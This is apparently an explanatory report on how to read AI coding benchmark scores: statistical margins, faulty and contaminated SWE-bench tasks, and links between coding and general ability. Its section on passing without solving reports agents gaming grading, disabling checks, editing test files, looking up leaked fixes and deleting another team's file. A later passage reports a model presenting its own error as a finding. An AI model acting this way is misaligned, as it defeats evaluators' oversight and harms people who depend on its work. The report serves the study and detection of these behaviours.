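Comparing results task by task is more informative than comparing totals, since tasks that both models pass or both fail don't help to separate them. In the earlier booking company example, model A passed 17 of 30 tasks without the file names and model B passed 24. Suppose B solved eight tasks that A failed, while A solved one that B failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If the split were 11 to 4, the totals would be the same, but that probability would be about 12%. The company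 should run the tasks again before relying on the second result.

Some published leads are too small to need any calculation. At the launch of Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8%. The benchmark has 74 tasks, so the gap is less than half the value of one task. The difference in cost was more useful, as Sol cost about 40% less to run, according to Terminal-Bench.

A lead larger than the sampling margin can still come from differences in setup. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations, and this uncertainty adds to sampling error. The GPT-5.4 results show that a difference in scaffolds can change scores by far more than 3 points.

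### Passing without solving the task

An agent can also pass the hidden tests without doing the work they are meant to check. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judges whether an agent cheated by what the evaluator intended, even if the agent broke no stated rule. If one model uses a loophole and another does the work as intended, comparing their scores puts the second at a disadvantage.

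Sometimes the agent finds the human fix for a SWE-bench task, which may still be in the repository's saved history or in a newer version of the software online. This differs from contamination because the agent finds the solution during the test. In other cases, the agent exploits the grading, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the tests.

CAISI looked for both kinds of cheating in its old SWE-bench Verified logs, using a language model to search the transcripts and people to confirm the successful cases. Out of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed two after looking up newer code, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one of those five, o4-mini disabled a check in the program that failed under certain conditions. The five tasks account for one percentage point of its score, enough to change a close ranking.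 Some models also edited the test files, but this didn't work because the evaluation software restored them before grading.

Evaluators can close many of these loopholes in advance. CAIS hides each repository's history until grading and blocks access to GitHub, though it warns that more capable models may find other ways around these restrictions. Terminal-Bench grades the agent's work in a separate container, and its reviewers have an agent try to cheat on each new task before they accept it.

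Evaluators still need to check the transcripts afterwards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then compared three ways to detect it. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Such judges can still miss cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measures its automated monitor against known examples and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

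In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeated its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

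| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the rates depend heavily on the scenarios. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test of this behaviour, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding test.

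An evaluator can't correct a coding score by subtracting the model's Gray Swan cheating rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE. Its 62.8% cheating rate elsewhere doesn't show that any of those passes were improper, but it is a good reason to read the transcripts. If the transcripts show that an agent passed a task by cheating, the evaluator can count that run as a failure and publish the score with and without the change.

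## Checking for faulty tests and memorised answers

Even with a careful setup, a coding score is unreliable if the tasks are faulty. Hidden tests sometimes reject correct code or accept code that leaves the bug in place, and a model can pass a fair test because it remembers the published fix. To check for both problems, auditors collect the tasks that strong models fail, have several engineers judge each one, classify the faults, and then probe the models for memorised solutions. OpenAI took all these steps with SWE-bench Verified before it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

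### Reviewing the tasks that models fail

It is sensible to start with the tasks models fail, since a task that no model passes reliably may be impossible rather than hard. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 of the 500 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each one, compared with three in the 2024 review. Another team checked any fault an engineer reported.

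The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). All 82 had passed the earlier review. OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of all 500.

The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. A test that accepts wrong code makes a task easier to pass, so many such tests would belong to tasks that o3 solved. To find them, an auditor also has to review a sample of the passes.

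### Kinds of fault

The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was over-strict tests, which accept only one way of writing the solution. OpenAI found them in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One of these tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who fixed this added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although that name isn't in the user's report. If an agent corrects the diagrams using a function with a different name, the tests fail with an import error before they can check its work.

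In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks involves SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function failed to return it. The task description mentions only this bug, but the original pull request resolved three issues, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed this bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had faults that fit neither group.

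Weak tests cause the opposite error. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index*, a collection of hard tasks drawn from other benchmarks, describes a CRUST-Bench task that an agent could pass by hard-coding a setting. Reviewers for the index considered the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. In one task from the GAIA2 benchmark, the simulation never produced the events the agent needed, so every run timed out.

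Some tasks have instructions that contradict their tests. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, from the music server Navidrome, the instructions require a function to return an empty value, but the hidden test checks for a value with the ID "1". An agent that follows the instructions fails, and the reference solution passes only because it doesn't follow them. A user reported this to Scale AI in August 2026, according to Morph, a company that sells coding tools.

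The grading software can also be at fault. Another report to Scale AI described a default 60-second timeout that could interrupt longer test runs, which are common in the Go and JavaScript projects. The software then counted the task as unresolved without showing an error. Rerunning the reference solutions would expose this kind of fault, but not the unfair Pylint test, because the reference solution passes it.

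### Probing for memorised solutions

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a suggestion that this parameter might have appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It appeared in 4.1. With that information, a model can meet a requirement that a programmer reading only the description would probably miss.

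To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given each task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit memorised details from the other model, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task the answers contained. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the solution in its prompts, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

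All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have guessed:

- GPT-5.2, given a task ID and a fragment of the issue, produced the exact condition that programmers had added to Django's login code, and named the function it belonged in.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in a task from the astronomy library Astropy. It also quoted four lines of the old code and the comment above them.
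- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It described the bug and wrote out both corrected lines, with their line numbers.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. It is unclear how much memory raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't publish a contamination rate for each model, and a model that can recite a two-line fix might also have been able to solve the task without having seen it. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, especially when the description left out something the tests required.

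Anthropic tried to measure how much memorisation affected scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorised. According to notes on the system card's SWE-bench results, the model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic then recalculated the pass rates with stricter and looser filters. *Benchmark Contamination*, a companion page of notes, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead on all three versions of SWE-bench at every filter setting.

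The two companies' findings are compatible, because memorised answers can raise every model's score without explaining why one model leads. But Anthropic's method relies on a Claude model to detect copied text, so it could easily miss a model that has memorised the idea behind a fix and writes different code to implement it.

Rewriting the questions is a more direct check for memorised answers. Anthropic made new versions of 100 questions from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers. Every model scored slightly higher on the new versions, which suggests that memorisation had helped little. Doing the same for a repository task would mean planting a comparable but different bug in a large codebase and writing new tests for it.

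### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro partly because its probe had found fewer and weaker signs of memorisation there. No model produced a complete reference solution word for word. To discourage developers from training on the public tasks, Scale AI had chosen projects with strong copyleft licences. These licences generally require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share their source on the same terms.

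OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026. By then, the best reported score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Some of that rise came from changes in how evaluators ran the test. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale AI's first experiments and 41.8% on its later leaderboard, where most models had up to 250 turns and no limit on cost. The 80.3% was Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores. The 23.3% and 80.3% scores therefore come from different organisations and probably from different scaffolds.

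For its audit, OpenAI first used an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from the project's conventions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
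- Five software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the overall estimate at about 30% and sorted the faults into over-strict tests, unstated requirements, weak tests and misleading instructions. The engineers agreed with the agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over weak tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

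The estimate could be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag got no deeper review and some of them may be faulty. It could also be too high, because engineers who see only suspicious tasks may become too ready to call a task broken.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. It released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after it published the audit, and Sol's reported SWE-Bench Pro score was 64.6%, about 15 points below Claude Fable 5's. But other groups had found similar problems. Terminal-Bench's reviewers rejected a SWE-Bench Pro task because its tests required particular log messages and hidden web page labels that the instructions never specified.

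Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro's grading in May 2026. It reported 8% false positives, where the tests accepted wrong code, and 25% false negatives, where they rejected correct code. VentureBeat reported that the grading was wrong in roughly a third of the trials overall, which is right only if both percentages are shares of all trials. If instead 8% of the wrong solutions passed and 25% of the correct ones failed, the overall error rate would be between 8% and 25%, or 16.5% with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

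Datacurve was also promoting a rival benchmark, and its announcement describes SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as changes to a single file, whereas Scale AI counts an average of 4.1 files per task. Both are reasons for some caution about Datacurve's exact error rates, although its findings point in the same direction as OpenAI's.

### How a model can pass a broken task

If OpenAI's counts are right, a model cannot score 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro without passing some broken tasks. That score means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent review found 200 broken tasks, leaving 531 sound ones, so even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed 56 broken ones. The engineers' review left 482 sound tasks, which raises the minimum to 105. If the model failed any sound tasks, it must have passed even more broken ones.

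The same calculation gives a more extreme result for SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, which means it passed 485 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit found 82 tasks faulty, leaving at most 418 sound ones, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the faulty tasks. OpenAI had said those faults made a task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

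Weak tests explain some of these passes, because a model can pass such tests with an incomplete fix, but they can't explain all of the passes. The engineers saw weak tests as the main problem in about 69 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. Even if a model passed all of those, at least 36 of the 105 passes would have to come from tasks with other faults.

A model can also guess what an over-strict test requires. The Pylint tests import `get_annotation` on the same line as an existing function, `get_visibility`. A programmer who followed that naming pattern could well choose the right name by luck. A skilled model may be good at such guesses because it has learned how programmers usually name things.

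A model may also have memorised the fix, as in the `edit_only` case. An agent that looks up the fix during the test gains the same advantage. Morph describes a March 2026 report in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the saved repository history in 21 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro runs. Finally, the reviewers may have been wrong about some tasks, and a model's code may have passed because the task was fair.

Separating these explanations requires looking at individual solutions rather than the total score. If an agent used a name that the task didn't mention but that follows the project's conventions, it may have guessed. If the name is arbitrary, or the agent reproduced an exact error message, it more likely remembered the solution or saw a leaked copy.

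Removing the broken tasks can raise or lower a score, depending on how many of them the model passed. In every case in the table below, the model passes 587 of 731 tasks, and the evaluator then removes the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

| Broken tasks passed | Sound tasks passed, of 482 | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 482 | 100% |
| 200 | 387 | 80.3% |
| 230 | 357 | 74.1% |

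Removing broken tasks raises a model's score if it did worse on them than on the whole benchmark, and lowers the score if it did better. Removing tasks with over-strict tests therefore tends to help a model that writes correct code in its own way, while removing tasks with weak tests tends to hurt a model that submits incomplete fixes. A model that memorised the answers can also lose points, because memorisation helped it most on the tasks with the least adequate instructions. Two models with the same original score could end up with very different scores, so an evaluator should recalculate each one from the task-by-task results instead of adding a fixed correction.

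### What the benchmarks' makers replied

In April 2026, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, replied on Hacker News to the criticism of SWE-bench Verified. He agreed that the benchmark was saturated, since Anthropic had reached 93.9%, but said that developers with lower scores still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks eventually saturate and that his team had already built successors such as CodeClash, in which models compete against each other.

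Press's argument works for large differences in score. A model that scores 40% is very probably a weaker coder than one that scores 90%, even if some tasks are broken. The argument doesn't help with small differences near the top. Another reader also pointed out that Press hadn't addressed the tests that reject valid solutions. Vals AI has since archived its leaderboard. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed", and its own evaluations use the 484 tasks it has validated on its systems.

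Scale AI initially welcomed OpenAI's criticism of the older benchmark. Bing Liu, its head of research, said in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026) that the same limitations had motivated SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI's experts had also checked the new benchmark's tests for relevance and unstable results, but OpenAI's second audit suggests that they missed many problems. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro page doesn't mention that audit.

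Scale AI released a revised public set, SWE-Bench Pro V2, on 22 September 2026. Morph reports that V2 has 642 validated tasks, keeps the agent offline while it works and regrades its code in a fresh environment. All 642 reference solutions pass, which confirms that the tests run but not that they are fair. V2 has 89 fewer tasks than the original set, in which OpenAI judged at least 200 broken. If all 642 tasks come from the original set, V2 still includes at least 111 of those, though Scale AI may have repaired them.

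### Choosing a remedy

Private tasks offer the strongest protection against memorised answers, and they can change the ranking. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 59.1% to 51.9% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but trailed it by 43.4% to 47.1% on the private ones. Each private score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the private result is close to a tie. However, keeping tasks private does not make a test fair, and it prevents outsiders from checking it.

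Public and private scores should also be compared under matching conditions. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on private tasks in Scale AI's first experiments, so comparing that result with its later public score of 41.8% greatly exaggerates the gap.

Fresh tasks can remain open to inspection, but once they are public, they can enter the training data of the next models. OpenAI suggests that benchmark makers password-protect their tasks and that developers filter their training data for canary strings, which are unique pieces of text placed in a benchmark to make copies easy to find. The filter works only if developers use it and people who repost the tasks keep the string.

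OpenAI also called for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. It argued that tests from pull requests are often too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. New tests can check behaviour that any correct solution would share, as DeepSWE's do. Writing such tests takes more work, and they can still contain mistakes. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside review, reports that one reference solution fails its own test. The review checked only 1 of the 113 tasks for originality, and the result agreed with Datacurve's claim.

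AI-assisted audits make it practical to examine hundreds of tasks and many attempts at each. But in OpenAI's experience, the agents reported fewer faults, especially weak tests, than the engineers did. The agents are most useful for deciding what people should check first. It would also help if the company whose models are being tested didn't run the audit alone.

For a small private benchmark, people can do most of this by hand. Suppose both of the booking company's models failed the same 5 of the 30 tasks without file names. The company could give the briefs for those five tasks to an engineer who hasn't seen the tests. If the engineer writes a correct refund rule but fails because a test requires a function named `late_refund`, the company should change the test to check the refund itself. It should then regrade both models' saved code, including the solutions that passed. To look for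 weak tests, the engineer could change the 48-hour limit to 47 hours in a correct solution and check whether the tests now fail.

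## Testing whether coding ability is separate from general ability

Models that code well also tend to do well at mathematics, science questions and most other tests, so a high pass rate on a coding test may mostly reflect general ability, even if the tasks are fair and no answers have leaked. An evaluator can check whether coding scores add anything by comparing models of the same general ability and seeing whether those that do better on one coding test also do better on others.

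### How closely benchmarks agree

The usual starting point is rank correlation. The evaluator orders the models from best to worst on each of two benchmarks and measures how similar the two orders are. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and opposite orders give −1. When no models tie, Spearman's formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on a coding test and B, A, C, E, D on a maths test. Four models move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ranks work better here than raw scores because a gain of five points can mean much more on one benchmark than on another, especially near saturation.

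Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks in a set of 15, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. It also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

A test from another category therefore predicts a model's rank nearly as well as a test from the same category. In the example above, a maths order of C, A, B, D, E would have given a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.8, yet both maths orders differ from the coding order on two of the ten pairs of models. But Epoch AI's medians combine all the categories, so the figures for coding alone could be different.

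### What a coding score adds

These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much coding tests have in common beyond general ability. Suppose two coding tests have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of g with some measure of general ability. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between the coding tests once general ability is held constant, is:

(r − g²) / (1 − g²)

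If r is 0.79, Epoch AI's median within a category, the answer depends heavily on g.

| Each coding test's correlation with the general measure | Correlation left between the coding tests |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 |

The first row uses the median correlation between categories, which treats a single maths or reasoning test as the measure of general ability. One test is a noisy measure, so this removes too little of general ability and makes coding look more separate than it is. The last row uses the median correlation between the ECI and the benchmarks in Epoch AI's study, which was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Removing general ability using that figure leaves the two coding tests with nothing in common. But the ECI already includes those benchmarks, so this calculation also removes some of the coding ability it is meant to detect.

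A fairer comparison would use a general index built without any coding benchmarks. The booking company from the earlier examples could run 20 recent models on its 30 tasks and predict each model's pass rate from that index. It could then add a public coding score to the prediction and test both versions on models it hadn't used to fit them. If the coding score doesn't reduce the error, the company can rely on the general index for a first shortlist.

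### Principal components

Rank correlation compares two benchmarks at a time, while principal component analysis can compare many at once. With only two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its coding score along the bottom and its maths score up the side. If models that are good at coding are usually good at maths, the points form a long, narrow cloud. A model's score on the first component is its position along the length of the cloud, and its score on the second is its position across the width.

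With more benchmarks, each component is a weighted sum of the scores. The first component captures as much of the variance, or spread, among the models as any single weighted sum can. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the ECI, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The coding test SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23, and Aider polyglot, another coding test, had the second-highest weight, 0.29.

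SWE-bench Verified's weight of 0.23 means that it supplies about 5% of the general component's total squared weight, because the squares of the weights add up to 1. It doesn't mean that 23% of a SWE-bench Verified score reflects general ability. A 5% share is typical for a benchmark on the list, which suggests that coding tests belong to the general component about as much as science and maths tests do.

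The second component was much smaller. Epoch AI compared it with the components found in random data of the same shape and judged it borderline. The component had positive weights for tests in which an agent does office work, uses a desktop computer or builds factories in the game Factorio, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

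This component is weak evidence for a separate coding ability. The weight on SWE-bench Verified isn't among its seven largest, which account for over 80% of the total. The component seems to reflect how well a model works through long tasks with tools, and repairing software is only one such task.

### How release dates inflate the results

Models can rank similarly on different tests even if the abilities being tested have little to do with each other. Suppose an evaluator tests three old models and three new ones on coding and maths. Within each generation, the maths ranking is the reverse of the coding ranking, so the rank correlation is −1. But every new model beats every old one on both tests, so the rank correlation across all six models is about +0.54.

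Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks can rank the models differently.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general component comes from this trend. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all of MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH. The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores.

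Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After he removed this trend, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. This suggests that the trend inflates the general component but doesn't fully account for it.

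Correcting for release date probably leaves some inflation, because a developer may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better at everything. An evaluator could reduce the remaining inflation by comparing models of similar size or training cost, though developers often keep both secret.

Krakauer's percentages also can't be set directly against Epoch AI's figure of about half. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is:

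(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five benchmarks and Krakauer's corrected average correlation of 0.71, this gives 77%, the share he found. So the share is largely another way of stating the average correlation, though it also depends on the number of benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.5, the first component would explain 60% of the variance across five benchmarks but only 51% across 39.

Missing scores add further uncertainty. Epoch AI filled the gaps in its component analysis with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some tests will also score similarly on the rest, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test. Krakauer took most of his scores from developers' technical reports and model cards, and developers choose which results to publish. If a developer with a strong maths model leaves out its poor coding score, the remaining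 models will look more alike than they should.

### Where coding falls once the general component is removed

Krakauer also looked for smaller groups of abilities by subtracting the first component and correlating what remained. HumanEval then correlated at +0.53 with GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and at −0.68 with GPQA Diamond. He interprets this as a split between carrying out procedures and reasoning about hard problems, which would make writing short functions more like step-by-step arithmetic than advanced science.

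He also argues that models gain some abilities partly at the expense of others, such as code at the expense of knowledge. The average correlation after the subtraction was −0.24, but this is not evidence of a trade-off, because the method produces a similar number even without one. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, subtracting the first component makes a model's remaining scores add up to almost zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones on others. If the remainders are about equally spread out, their average correlation must be about −1/4.

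The link between HumanEval and GSM8K is more convincing because it also appears without this subtraction. After the correction for release date alone, their scores had a correlation of +0.90, the highest of any pair. Even so, when Krakauer compared his results with randomly shuffled data, he couldn't confirm a second component in any of his groups of models.

His strongest evidence that coding ability is separate from general ability is a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But few of his models had scores on both, and recent ones score close to the maximum on HumanEval. On a saturated test, small mistakes and chance largely determine the ranking, so the scores will correlate poorly with those on any other test. A low correlation can therefore result from either saturation or a separate ability. To distinguish the two, an evaluator can check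 whether the benchmark's scores still correlate with scores on other coding tests.

HumanEval is also a poor proxy for current software work. Krakauer's main analysis excludes SWE-bench Verified because only about eight of its 39 models had a score on that benchmark.

### One underlying ability or many trained together

Measuring the general component, even perfectly, wouldn't explain why models improve at so many things at once. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which it calls "deep" and "contingent".

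On the deep reading, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves this ability improves coding, maths and everything else. Early progress in language models seemed to fit this reading, because training on ordinary web text produced models that beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

On the contingent reading, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one individually. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for the training data to build them. AlphaGo is an extreme example of an ability that didn't transfer, since it played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

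Both readings predict roughly the same table of scores, so more correlations of the same kind won't show which is correct. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if one kind of training improved everything. But they could be buying it even if it does help with other tasks.

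Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they couldn't have practised, then checking whether the scores follow the general component. A close match would favour the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so such exceptions could look more common than they are.

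A developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of a model with the same computing power, one on extra coding tasks and the other on extra tasks of many kinds. It could then test both on new problems in law, chemistry and maths. If the coding copy did about as well as the other in those subjects, coding practice would have improved its general ability.

Which of these readings is correct matters little to a company picking a model today, because the correlations hold either way. It matters for forecasts because, if coding and general ability are separate, a developer that stops investing in code could fall behind at coding while its general score keeps rising.

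### What the choice of models and tests can hide

The ADeLe Team, whose method rates how much of each ability a task demands, argues that component analysis suits people better than AI systems. The analysis relies on differences between the models in the sample, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. If all the models can write valid Python, that skill won't appear as a component, however much the tasks depend on it. The components may also change with each generation of models, whereas the structure of human abilities is stable from one generation to the next. The ADeLe Team notes that one earlier study of language models found three factors and another found one.

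The team also objects that Epoch AI's benchmarks cover too few kinds of task and are mostly reasoning and maths tests. This is somewhat unfair, since three of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights on the first component are coding tests, and several others in the data involve computer use. But the general point holds, because adding ten more coding benchmarks would make a coding component more likely to appear, even if the models stayed the same.

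ADeLe instead starts from 18 abilities that its designers chose in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Raters use a written scale to mark how much of each ability a task requires, and a model's results on many rated tasks form its ability profile. In tests with 15 models, these profiles helped predict which tasks a model would pass, including tasks from benchmarks that the prediction system wasn't trained on. Applied to coding, the method could show whether a bug is hard because of the programming or because of the specialist knowledge it requires. However, choosing the 18 abilities in advance doesn't show that they are separate, and the tests included no models newer than early 2025.

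Adding people to the sample shows how much the result depends on who takes the tests. Most people find the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark easy and do little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can represent both patterns. Researchers have therefore fitted a version of the ECI that has four scales and includes human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The scales correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

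Coding didn't get its own scale. SWE-Bench Pro instead helped define the agentic scale, together with the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Like the Claude component, this scale groups tests more by how an agent has to work than by subject. The four scales are far from settled, because only 6% of the possible scores were available and repeated runs produced different scales until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything.

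### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Correlations across many models can also hide differences between the top models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI but lower on the software version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering 11 professional fields but called it bad at software engineering.

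Epoch AI also tested whether models could take over its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, which had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Six models were each given a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

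Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% in the first round. Staff graded the work against the standards they apply to each other. The score is the percentage of items on the grading list that the work met, and only work scoring 100% would be acceptable without changes.

Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the employee standard.

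A top score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job to an employer's standard. Most of the benchmarks behind the index use automatic grading, which can't easily reward a clear chart or a well-chosen experiment. But the choice of tasks lowers the models' scores, because Epoch AI leaves out work that they can already do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

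Only one of the five areas in the first round, interactive data tools, consists mainly of programming, so the test doesn't measure coding separately. Comparing the models' coding would take many more such tasks and a separate score for them. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. One of GPT-6 Astra's failures shows why the average can mislead. While running a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models' abilities, a mistake it could have made even if its code had no bugs.

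## Putting a coding score on the same scale as a general index

If a model scores 80% on one coding benchmark and 48% on another, those percentages alone don't show whether it is better or worse at coding than at other work, because each depends on how hard the benchmark is. The ECI accounts for this by estimating every benchmark's difficulty together with every model's ability. The SWE-ECI then uses the same difficulties to rate models on software alone.

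### How the ECI joins different benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assigns one number to each model's ability and one to each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can both have ratings. A third number, the slope, describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines the three in one formula:

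predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, and D and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a more able model should score higher.

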